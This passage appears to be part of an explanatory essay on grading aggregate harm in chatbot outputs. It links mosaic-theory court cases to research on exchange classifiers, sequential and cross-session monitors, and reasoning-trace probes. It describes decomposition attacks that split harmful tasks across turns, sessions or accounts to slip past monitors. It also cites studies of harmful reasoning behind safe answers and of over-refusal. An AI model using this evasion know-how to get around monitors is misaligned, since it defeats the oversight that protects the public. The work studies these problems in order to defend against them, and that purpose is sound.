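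Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. He wrote that due recognition must be given to the "human skills and expertise" behind the article (the opinion is reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*). The writer needed enough knowledge to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or make good guesses. The judge also found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the American one. A writer who says which of several published accounts is right gives readers information that isn't in the accounts.

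Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. He saw a danger that it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys". In effect, he was assessing the article's uplift for one kind of reader.

The *Progressive* case supports a mosaic rule less strongly than it may seem to. Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not public, so the ruling didn't depend only on the assembly of public facts. It was also a preliminary order under a statute specific to nuclear information, and no higher court reviewed its reasoning. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material in September. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is only a dismissal, dated 1 October. The magazine then published the article.

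Chatbots usually do more than gather facts in Quist's sense. Asked how to keep bees alive through the winter, a model chooses among conflicting advice, drops what is out of date and puts the steps in order. A beginner with the same eight websites might not manage any of this. A grader who checks only whether each sentence appears somewhere online will miss this selection, which could be most of what the user gained. Graders would do better to ask what the model chose, corrected or ranked, and whether the user could have done that alone.

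### Whether saved effort counts

Quist considered an exception for compilations that take substantial effort to produce. Officials already applied this reasoning to scientific data, and could classify results that an adversary might obtain by well-known methods if obtaining them would use up a lot of the adversary's resources. Quist mentioned that the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, had a guideline of 15 person-years of work.

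Quist rejected the exception anyway, because gathering public facts takes only time, while scientific work takes expertise even when the method is familiar. Copyright and trade secret law supported his position, since most courts did not protect a compilation merely because someone had worked hard on it.

This is the least convincing part of the study. Copyright law determines who may profit from a list, which has little to do with how much the list helps an adversary. If a published compilation saves an adversary 15 years of clerical work, the adversary can use that time for something else, whether or not the work takes expertise.

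Two years earlier, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court had given weight to the effort needed to find scattered records. A journalist and a press group had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, its compiled record of his arrests, charges and convictions. Such entries are often public at the courthouse or police station where the events took place, but the difficulty of finding them had protected the man's privacy. The Court let the FBI withhold the compilation because releasing it would invade that privacy. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a person might find by searching offices around the country and a computerized summary in one place.

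Quist did not discuss the decision, but the two positions can be reconciled. Quist had in mind a foreign government with staff to spare, which would gather the pieces even without help, so the effort involved would only delay it. The Court was concerned with people who might be curious about a neighbor but wouldn't visit a dozen courthouses to find out more. The Court was also applying a privacy exemption, so its decision doesn't show that officials may classify public facts whenever they are tedious to collect.

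Impatient individuals probably outnumber intelligence services among those who misuse chatbots. The Court's view is closer to the truth for these individuals, and a grader should count the work an answer saves them. An answer saves less work as freely available models get better at gathering the same facts. Expert selection of facts may stay valuable longer, at least until those models can do that too.

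### Which rules work for a chatbot

The keystone principle works only for someone who controls the pieces. The executive order is similarly limited to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that runs a chatbot controls what its own model writes, but it can't withdraw a textbook from libraries or stop another company's model from supplying what its own leaves out. Omitting a key piece from an answer still helps if the piece is hard to find elsewhere, but it does very little if a web search turns it up at once.

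Quist's rule for compilations fails along with the principle. We can infer that the whole is harmless from its harmless parts only if someone has already found the key part and classified it. Nobody has done this for the public facts that a model learned in training. A grader who finds every paragraph acceptable therefore can't conclude that the whole answer is acceptable, however carefully they scored each paragraph.

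Section 1.7(e) is easier to adapt, once we drop its requirement that the government control the information. A grader can name the larger secret, as courts expect officials to do, check that no single fragment reveals it, and describe the harm that revealing it would cause. If one fragment does reveal it, the grader should flag that fragment and doesn't need a mosaic argument. The practice of sending new cases to someone with more authority also seems worth copying, because an imaginative grader can find a connection between almost any two paragraphs.

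Quist's expert reader needs more adjustment. An expert who knows all the public literature is the right person to notice that four harmless paragraphs imply a dangerous fifth. But that expert gains little when a chatbot combines them, while a beginner may gain a lot. A grader should probably use the expert's knowledge to find the connection, then judge how much it would help a more ordinary user.

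Answering that second question requires checking what is already available. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the department had classified bulletins listing its technical reports because it considered the entries sensitive when collected. The appeals court accepted that a compilation could be secret, but sent the case back for further fact-finding, including on whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalog that anyone could read at a public library.

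Quist worried that when officials classify information they can't protect, people take the rest of the classification system less seriously. A chatbot that refuses to summarize a library catalog could cause the same reaction. Its users can get the same information at the library, so they may assume that the chatbot's other refusals are pointless too.

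## How much text the classifier reads before it decides

A judge who doubts a mosaic claim can ask the agency for the rest of the file. An automatic classifier gets only the text that its designers chose to give it, and it can't connect two fragments unless that text contains both. The designers might give it one passage of output, or everything a person has asked over several weeks. For the ship with the secret port, the options look like this:

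| What the classifier reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One passage of output | A sentence that names the port | The answer "the third one", which means nothing without the question |
| The output with its conversation | "The third one", after a question about where the ship is going | Harm that no single answer brings about |
| A run of requests, judged together | Questions about the coats, adaptors, charts and toll in one conversation | A note from another session |
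| All of one user's sessions | Four notes from four sessions | Notes that the person obtained under another account or from another source |

The classifier can read exactly the same text in the two middle rows, but in one it judges the latest output in light of the conversation, and in the other it judges the requests taken together.

### An answer together with its question

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared, without the prompt. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement called an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone. Once the model begins to write, the classifier scores the answer in small batches of tokens (words or parts of words), reading each batch with the whole conversation so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.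 The system saves its earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each batch. The team did no special training for this and simply gave whole exchanges to a classifier they had trained on prompts.

Testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers, and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier had roughly half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old pair, but used about 50% more computing power.

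The difference is less certain than the large query counts suggest, because it is based on only 15 successes. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The time testers needed also favors the new system, but that comparison is based on even fewer cases. Four methods worked on all eight questions under the old system, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own account, while only one did under the new system, after 100 hours.

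The two systems also guarded different models. The old one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size seems more important. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old output classifier, which is why the new system needs more compute. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a more capable model and not from the extra text. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test the same classifier model on the answers with and without the conversation.

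Context may also help the classifier recognize harmless answers. A list of ports looks less suspicious after a question about cruise holidays. On Anthropic's production traffic, the old system refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, although the difference in model size could explain part of the drop.

The team then removed the extra cost by having a small classifier read every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one, which cut the total to 28% of the old system's cost. In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. The probe is a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, smoothed so that one odd token doesn't set it off. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This version costs 3.5% as much as the old system. Anthropic puts that at about 1% on top of the cost of running the model, so a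 company has little reason to judge answers without the conversation they belong to.

### What a run of requests adds up to

An exchange classifier still judges the latest answer. If someone asks about the coats, the adaptors, the charts and the toll one at a time, each answer might pass even in context, because none of them does much harm.

In 2025, Brown and colleagues measured how much a single request reveals. They took a set of questions that guarded models refused and a set that the models answered, and split both into smaller requests. They labeled a smaller request harmful if it came from a refused question. Llama Guard, a freely available moderation model, then scored each request separately.

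The detector reached an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Training the detector on a fifth of the examples raised its AUC to 0.76.

The low score may reflect a lack of information in the requests rather than a flaw in the detector. Each request was given the label of the larger question it came from, and its own wording may reveal little or nothing about whether that question was harmful.

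A sequential monitor reads the requests cumulatively. It scores the coats, then the coats and adaptors together, and so on. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* describes one that Chen, Joshi and colleagues built by carefully prompting a small model. They called the problem "surprisingly easy" and reported that the monitor defended against 93% of split-up tasks, a higher rate than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. They also reported that it remained robust when they mixed in many unrelated tasks.

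Pramod and colleagues point out that the test behind the 93% figure gave credit for an alarm at any time up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor could therefore get credit for an alarm raised before anything had gone wrong.

They checked the timing with their own benchmark, from October 2026. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless split-up tasks from Chen and colleagues' data and had a language model act out each one as a transcript of an agent using tools. Adding transcripts of refusals and of a different kind of attack brought the total to about 6,200 transcripts, and they tested 17 monitor configurations on them.

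A monitor that read only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole history reached 0.96. The 0.90 is much higher than Brown and colleagues' 0.60, but in many of these transcripts the agent does something openly harmful, such as drafting a fraudulent email, well before it finishes the task. One such message is enough to identify the transcript as harmful. Many of these tasks therefore contain parts that aren't strictly fragments, and the benchmark probably understates how much reading the whole history helps when every part is harmless.

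Giving the monitor more history made its alarms less well timed. The team let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The full-history monitor then caught 96% of the harmful ones, but at best it raised its first alarm in the right period for 17%. The current-message monitor caught 78% and timed the first alarm correctly for 33%. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. One of Chen and colleagues' own prompts caught 94% and timed the first alarm correctly for 14%.

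Changing the monitor's instructions helped more than changing the amount of text. A monitor given the same full history but told to score only the agent's current action timed 43% correctly, and its AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.952. The best result, 50%, came from a two-step monitor that quotes the relevant parts of the history and then scores only the quotations. The monitor's instructions mattered even more when the harmful instruction came from a tool's output, such as an email, instead of from the user. In that case, the monitor that judged the tasks as a whole scored 0.52, close to chance, while the one that judged the agent's action scored 0.985.

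The team made copies of the harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent declines at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that were supposed to judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, apparently because they were still responding to how dangerous the conversation sounded.

The timing figures are rougher than the AUCs. A language model labeled where the harm began in each of the split-up tasks, and when a different model relabeled 40 transcripts, it chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. A single model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools.

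Other recent monitors also read the whole conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) surveys some of them, including TurnGate, which tries to block the earliest turn that would make harm possible. The survey attributes the interest in this approach to tests in which humans who could hold a conversation got past defenses more than 70% of the time, while single messages had beaten the same defenses less than 10% of the time.

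### One person's sessions

When the requests are spread across separate sessions, the monitor needs a record of them. The simplest record is a list of the user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. Brown and colleagues found that this works well when about half of the listed requests are harmful, but poorly when harmful ones are rare.

One proposed defense uses a detector to score every request and keeps the 30 with the highest scores in a buffer, however old they are. A second model reads those 30 together, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If it decides that the user is, the system denies that user's later requests.

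How much the buffer helped depended on the second model. With the specially trained Llama Guard, AUC rose only from 0.76 on single requests to 0.79 with the buffer of thirty. With Llama-3-70B, a much larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model may have done worse on single requests because judging them mostly takes familiarity with harmful requests, and better with the buffer because that takes reasoning about how requests fit together.

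Precision, the share of flagged users who are harmful, still fell as harmless requests came to outnumber harmful ones. Part of the reason may be that the buffer keeps only the requests that look most suspicious. The 30 most suspicious of 400 ordinary requests will probably include a few that look alarming out of context, and the second model never reads the other 370.

The buffer also chooses each request by its individual score, so nothing would make it keep either share of the secret number. Isak and Dressman, who studied separate sessions, similarly found that compressing a noisy history along one dimension can lose the relevant signal. They recommended recording what the user has enabled the system to produce.

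Summaries preserve more information than scores. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built when it first let Claude operate a computer. The paper's example of aggregate harm is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. One click doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

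A model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Another step combines these summaries, sometimes hundreds of them and usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. This meets the requirement from the court cases fairly well, because someone who disputes the alarm can look at the interactions that led to it.

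Staff compared the individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The team found the combined reports reliable in practice but harder to measure. A model summarizing a single interaction may leave out a detail, such as the canal toll, that matters only in combination with details from other interactions. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) also found that computer-using agents remain much harder to monitor than chatbots, even with hierarchical summaries.

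### Finding the requests that belong together

A monitor could instead keep the full history and, for each new request, look up earlier ones that might serve the same purpose. Liao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026). Their harmless example is a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search engine looks for similar texts, so it would treat these as three separate subjects.

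The team therefore trained a small model to place requests near each other if they came from the same task, even when the wording and subject differed. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves its nearest neighbors from a bank of past requests. A general-purpose language model then reads the new request with those neighbors, infers the most likely task and judges that task.

On reworded requests, the first ten results included 65% of the other parts of the same task, compared with 59% for a general-purpose search model more than 25 times larger. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 52% of the requests that came from harmful tasks when given one neighbor and 74% when given five. About 91% of its alarms were correct, but that figure would be lower in real traffic, where harmful tasks are much rarer. A 14-billion-parameter judge gave fewer false alarms but flagged only 59% of the harmful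 requests, so the advantage of a stronger judge in Brown and colleagues' test doesn't hold everywhere.

Similar-looking requests hurt retrieval much more than the sheer number of requests did. When the team hid the test requests among 50,000 real ones from chatbot users, the top result still belonged to the right task about 96% of the time. They then added five similar-looking requests from other tasks for each test request, and the figure dropped to 77%. When the bank held both lookalikes and other complete tasks, the five search models tested found a correct top result for only 51% to 62% of requests from harmful tasks, compared with 88% to 96% for harmless ones. A monitor like this would probably struggle most with users who have many legitimate questions about a sensitive subject, such as chemistry students.

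### Requests from several accounts

Every record of this kind depends on knowing which sessions belong to the same person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, tests a monitor that groups requests across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system then adds the request to the nearest group of similar ones, regardless of who sent them. A language model reads the group only if the new request looks suspicious or the group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones.

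With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, this system caught 81% to 87% of cyberattacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, this system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and each refused 1.5% of harmless conversations. Real traffic is likely to contain a far smaller share of attacks, and the team acknowledges that the system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. About 99% of requests had negligible extra delay.

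Six testers also spent two months probing the system. For this monitor at least, the chance of an alarm rose over the first few thousand tokens of a conversation and then leveled off, but it kept rising as related text accumulated in other sessions.

When a classifier groups accounts, it may combine answers that no single user has. If one stranger asks about winter coats and another about canal tolls, their questions together point to the port, but neither person has both answers. Aggregate harm requires someone who can put the answers together. An alarm about a group should therefore include some evidence that the accounts are connected, beyond the fact that their requests fit together.

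Sometimes an AI company can't link requests to users. *TwinGate* (2026) is a defense for such traffic. In its tests, a simpler system called Window Monitor flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic, which would make that system unusable. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) looks for patterns across users without trying to block anyone in real time. Anthropic reported using it to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed, though Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic had published no measurements of how well this works.

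### The privacy cost of long records

A company can check a conversation while it happens and then delete it. To judge anything wider, it has to keep something.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Fable and Mythos models, including for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. It already kept consumer-plan users' inputs and outputs for safety purposes. Anthropic said it made the change because some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests.

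Businesses objected that the rule made the models hard to use with sensitive information, and by September Anthropic was backing away from it (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Anthropic is now introducing a system that combines automated monitoring with the option to store the retained data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. In August, OpenAI had announced a system meant to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs.

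It isn't yet clear how much evidence such systems can carry from one session to the next. If a system keeps nothing after a session ends, no monitor will read the coats and the canal toll together. It could keep a score or a summary without the original text, but that would still be a record about a person, and sometimes an unfair one. A buffer of someone's 30 most suspicious requests stores much less than a full history, but it leaves out the ordinary requests that might explain them. Sumers and colleagues put summaries under the same access controls as the original text, which seems right.

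Liao and colleagues say that before using their retrieval system, a company would have to settle questions of consent, retention, access and auditing, among others. They also warn that the system could mistake unrelated old requests for parts of a harmful plan and block an innocent user. For example, someone who asked about coats in January and canals in March might be blocked and never learn why. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance and note that it would interrupt people whose requests the model was about to decline anyway.

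Better records can require more intrusive checks at the start. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that stronger identity or payment checks would make it harder to spread requests over many accounts. Such checks would also make it easier to trace a history to a named person, including for anyone who stole the history. Anthropic limited this loss of privacy somewhat by applying its rule only to its most capable models. A weaker model's answers usually provide less uplift, so there is less reason to keep a history of them.

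## Judging a model's reasoning as well as its answer

The monitors in the previous section read users' requests, a model's answers and an agent's actions. Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, and it can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for this reasoning. If a model reasons for pages about a dangerous request and then refuses in one line, a grader has to decide which text to score and what to score it for.

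### A refusal that gives away the port

Suppose a navy's chatbot can read the supply records of the ship with the secret destination. Someone asks it where the ship is going. It writes the trace below, then answers that it can't discuss the destination.

| Sentence in the trace | Ports still possible for someone reading the trace |
|---|---|
| The user wants the destination, which is secret. | 16 |
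| The order for winter clothing points to a cold port, so I won't mention it. | 8 |
| The plug adaptors would narrow that down, so I'll leave them out too. | 4 |
| I also shouldn't bring up the charts of the western coast. | 2 |
| The canal toll in the budget would be another clue. | 1 |
| I'll decline politely. | 1 |

The model sets aside every clue, as it should, and never names the port. It may not have worked out which port it is. But anyone who reads the whole trace can name the port with certainty, while someone who sees only the answer has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing it.

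A grader could be judging the information in the trace, the model's decision, or what the trace predicts about the answer. The information is harmful because the sentences together reveal the secret, but the decision is not, since the model chose to withhold each clue. As a predictor of the answer, the trace correctly indicates a refusal. A single label of "safe" or "unsafe" would leave out at least one of these findings.

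Conversely, a trace can contain a harmful decision but no harmful information. Suppose the model reasons that the user is probably a sailor's parent and decides to reveal the port, but then finds that the supply records are missing and answers that it doesn't know. Most of the trace predicts a harmful answer, but the model never gives one.

Each kind of judgment therefore needs its own label. A label for information should describe what a reader could learn and from which sentences. A label for a decision should describe how a sentence moves the model toward or away from helping. A prediction is a probability, which someone can later check against the answer.

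### Harmful information behind a safe answer

*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) gives a real example of a reasoning trace that is worse than its answer. The model's answer discouraged a physical confrontation with a neighbor, but its reasoning had considered a secluded place because there would be fewer witnesses. A grader who read only the answer would have missed this.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well moderation models judge such reasoning. They collected 5,000 combinations of a prompt, a trace and an answer. Three language models labeled each text as safe or unsafe and quoted a passage to justify the label. By majority vote, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe. Those shares don't show how often ordinary models produce unsafe text, because two of the four models that wrote the traces were copies edited to suppress refusals.

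The team then tested 18 moderation models and scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts it catches. Fourteen models did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the strongest model on traces, dropped only slightly, from 88% on prompts to 86% on answers and 84% on traces. WildGuard, which other researchers often use to label their data, fell from 86% to 70% to 60%.

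The moderation models were much worse at quoting the evidence. YuFeng-XGuard-8B again did best, but the words it quoted overlapped with those the annotators quoted by only 12% to 15%. It scored no better on prompts than on traces, so the length of traces probably isn't the main reason for the low overlap.

Wu and colleagues accepted only continuous quotations as evidence, which is also a problem for judging aggregate harm. If the four clues to the port were pages apart, no short continuous passage would show why the trace was unsafe. An annotator would need to quote all four and explain how they fit together, much as Judge Tatel wanted the government to explain its list of detainees.

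### How a model talks itself into helping

HarmThoughts, the set of labeled traces from Kakkar and colleagues, covers decisions as well as information. The team started with 4,358 traces that four freely available reasoning models had generated for an earlier dataset. They sampled 785 of the traces rated harmful in that dataset and 233 of those rated partially harmful.

Eight people labeled 691 sentences from 13 traces and agreed fairly well. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled the full dataset, seeing each sentence within its whole trace. The sixteen labels fall into these groups:

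| Group | What the sentences do | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Override a recognized need to refuse, recast the request as acceptable, or add a warning while helping anyway | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assume that the user means well, or adopt a persona that would help | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Divide the task into steps, supply technical knowledge, check it, or work around an obstacle | 60.5% |
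| Concealing harm | Explain how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Safety-preserving | Note a risk, suggest a safer alternative, or refer to a rule | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Consider the user's intent or the ethics without reaching a conclusion, or add nothing of substance | 22.6% |

The harmful decisions are the sentences that disable safety or enable compliance, and they make up about 5% of the total. Most of the other harmful sentences supply or organize information. A grader who reports only that 69% of the sentences are harmful is therefore mostly counting information, and learns little about how the models came to help.

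A model often starts a harmful task without a visible decision to do so. In about 70% of the traces where the model went on to carry out the harmful task, the team found neither a safety concern nor a justification for helping in the five sentences before it began.

Kakkar and colleagues also tested how well probes of the models' internal activity could assign the labels. They used macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. The probes scored about 0.70 to 0.85 with the labels merged into harmful and safe, and about 0.25 to 0.50 with all sixteen labels. On the sixteen labels, language models acting as judges scored between 0.33 and 0.56, and a small model that the team trained for the task scored 0.64.

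Some of the probes' drop was unavoidable, since choosing among sixteen labels is harder than choosing between two. Macro F1 also gives the 296 sentences that override a refusal the same weight as the 22,310 that supply technical knowledge. The best type of probe ranked the correct label in its top five about 97% of the time. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current ones may do better. The monitors classified each sentence on its own, without the context that some labels depend on.

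Still, the scores are a reason not to trust a monitor's fine-grained labels just because it separates harmful from safe text well. A monitor that correctly flags a trace may fail to identify whether the model overrode a refusal or only considered the user's intent.

One of the paper's findings appears to confuse ratings of reasoning with ratings of answers. For seven requests, the paper gives two models' outputs different safety ratings, and in two of these cases the model with the safer rating had the larger share of harmful reasoning sentences (62.5% against 41.7% in one). The paper presents this as evidence that safe outputs can mask unsafe reasoning. But across the whole dataset, the ratings of 1 and 0.5 add up to exactly the total from counting each harmful trace as 1 and each partially harmful trace as 0.5, so they appear to be ratings of the traces. If so, the finding shows that an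 overall rating of a trace can disagree with a count of its harmful sentences, which is useful to know but isn't about answers.

### What the trace predicts about the answer

Even when a trace contains a visible decision, the decision may have no effect on the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four freely available reasoning models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They trained a probe on each model's internal state at the first token of its trace, before any visible deliberation. The probe could predict whether the model would refuse or help, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 depending on the model. The text of the first token was nearly useless for predicting this.

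Next, they cut traces short and had the model write eight answers from each shortened trace. Their measure of disagreement is 0 if all eight answers are of the same kind, and averages 0.875 if each answer is a coin toss. It already averaged below 0.2 when the model had only the first 20% of the trace. Since a single differing answer gives 0.44, all eight answers must have been of the same kind for more than half of the traces cut to that length.

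The team also looked for points where the reasoning visibly swings from refusing toward helping or back. Between 15% and 34% of traces had at least one. For each swing, the team generated 100 answers from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to whether the model refused. The rest usually pushed the answer in the direction their wording suggested.

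A grader who reads a model arguing itself out of a refusal should therefore be cautious about concluding that the argument caused the harmful answer. The grader should still label the passage as a harmful decision in the text, but the passage is weak evidence of how the model would have answered without it.

Ri and colleagues labeled only the final answers, using the votes of four moderation models, so their results can't show whether a trace contains harmful information. The trace about the port would count as a refusal throughout, even though it reveals the secret. They also studied only moderate-sized models, and larger ones may deliberate more effectively.

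Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used a probe to estimate, at every token of the reasoning trace, the probability that the answer would be harmful. They called this series of estimates a probe trajectory. Across seven models, the trace and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, so a grader can't simply judge one and assume the other matches.

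When a probe read one token at a time, its estimate moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Combining the signal across tokens made the estimate much steadier. On the main test, probes that kept the strongest signals so far had an average AUC of about 0.93, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the last token. Language models that read the trace and predicted whether the answer would be harmful scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

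The probes did worse on the cases where they would be most useful, those in which the trace looked safe but the answer was harmful. They caught only about 40% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Some of the apparent mismatches may be labeling mistakes, because WildGuard labeled the answers, and it had an F1 of only 70% on answers in Wu and colleagues' test.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their predictions improved gradually as the probe read more of the trace, which seems to conflict with the outcome being mostly settled after 20% of it. The results may differ because the two teams predicted different things. Whether a model will refuse may be settled almost immediately, while how much harmful detail it includes if it complies may be settled only later.

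### What users can see

What a company displays partly determines whether anyone sees the information in a reasoning trace. In February 2025, Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning visible (Anthropic, *Claude's extended thinking*, 2025). The Claude 4 models returned summaries instead, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

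Anthropic's current rules are stricter. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can receive a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, no readable reasoning. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back so the model can continue from it. Anthropic may redact parts of the reasoning for safety, and several models may refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

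OpenAI similarly doesn't expose raw reasoning but lets developers ask for a summary, according to its guide from when GPT-5.5 was its recommended model. However, its freely downloadable gpt-oss models write their reasoning as ordinary text, with markers that separate it from the answer, as software developer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026. Anyone who runs such a model can read all of its reasoning.

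### Whether unseen reasoning counts as disclosure

The main argument for scoring only what reaches the reader comes from the definition of uplift. Text that nobody outside the company reads doesn't help anyone do harm. If the navy's chatbot shows only its refusal, the person who asked gets no help with the port.

Harmful material in a trace can also serve a harmless purpose. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included potentially dangerous content, Anthropic hid that part from users but let the model keep writing it, because it might be important for reaching a benign answer. Similarly, the navy's chatbot may need to recognize that the canal toll is a clue in order to leave it out, and a grader who marked it down for this would be penalizing it for being careful.

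However, a trace that is hidden today may not stay hidden. Companies change their display rules, although Anthropic's change between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 was toward showing less. A company may keep traces in its logs, where staff could read them or an intruder could steal them. Users may also persuade a model to repeat its reasoning, a possibility Anthropic seems to take seriously, since it refuses such requests.

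Summaries of a model's reasoning can disclose information too. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) treated the summaries shown in ChatGPT as another place where the model might break its content rules. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported a separate safety score for summaries. On a standard test with harmful requests, the summarizer scored 0.95, so about one summary in twenty was unsafe, while the models' answers scored 0.98 or higher in nearly every category.

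The argument from uplift seems right about disclosure, but the trace could leak, which is a good reason to record what it contains as well. Classification officers already separate what has been disclosed from what a file would reveal if someone opened it. The navy marks a file containing all four supply notes secret even if it has never left the safe. A grader can likewise score the answer and any displayed summary for disclosure, then record separately what the full trace would reveal. If users can read the raw trace, as with gpt-oss, it's part of the output and should count in full.

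A grader should score the summary as its own text. A user learns almost nothing about the port from "The model considered the supply records and declined", but can narrow it to four ports from "The model considered the winter clothing and the canal toll, then declined".

It's less clear whether companies should use scores for a model's reasoning to train it. Kakkar and colleagues favor rewarding individual reasoning steps, because rewarding only a safe-looking answer may leave harmful reasoning in place. In 2025, Anthropic raised a possibility it called much more speculative, that models might learn to hide certain thoughts if they found out during training that others would see those thoughts.

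Ri and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. They tested three methods that insert safety reminders into a model's reasoning. On one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, these reduced the rate at which it helped with harmful requests from 71% to between 31% and 38%, but roughly doubled the rate at which it refused harmless ones, from 21% to between 44% and 49%. The reasoning also contained fewer changes of mind that affected the answer. A grader who rewarded safety language in the reasoning might have scored this as better deliberation, when the main change was that the model refused more often.

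## Combining the scores of parts into one score

A grader who has scored every paragraph of an answer, or every step of a reasoning trace, usually still has to give one verdict on the whole. Suppose a text has n parts and a classifier gives each one a score p between 0 and 1, the probability that this part is harmful. The simplest ways to combine the scores give very different results:

| Rule | Formula | Twenty parts at 0.05 | One part at 0.9, ninety-nine at 0.01 | A hundred parts at 0.01 |
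|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | max(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Average | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Sum | p₁ + … + pₙ | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| At least one harmful part | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Highest moving average | mₜ = 0.5pₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁ | 0.05 | about 0.45 | 0.01 |

The moving average starts at zero and combines each part's score, in order, with the previous result. The grader could also ignore the part scores and have a judge score the whole text in one reading. No formula can predict the judge's score, because it depends on what the text contains.

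Averaging gives the text with one part at 0.9 a score of 0.019, barely more than the 0.01 for a text with nothing suspicious in it, so that part is easy to miss. Taking the highest score makes the part easy to find, but it gives a text with twenty slightly suspicious parts the same score as a text with one.

The "at least one" formula responds to both, but its result also rises with length. A hundred parts scored 0.01 get almost the same result as twenty scored 0.05, and a beekeeping manual with five hundred paragraphs scored 0.01 would get 0.99. A grader who used this formula with a fixed threshold would flag most long texts.

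The formula also assumes that the parts are independent. Suppose the classifier gives all twenty parts a score of 0.05 because it is unsure about one word that appears in each of them. Then either all the parts are harmful or none are, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 0.05, the highest score. If instead exactly one part must be harmful, the chance is 1, the sum of the scores. The true chance can be anywhere between these two values.

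### Adding to the highest score

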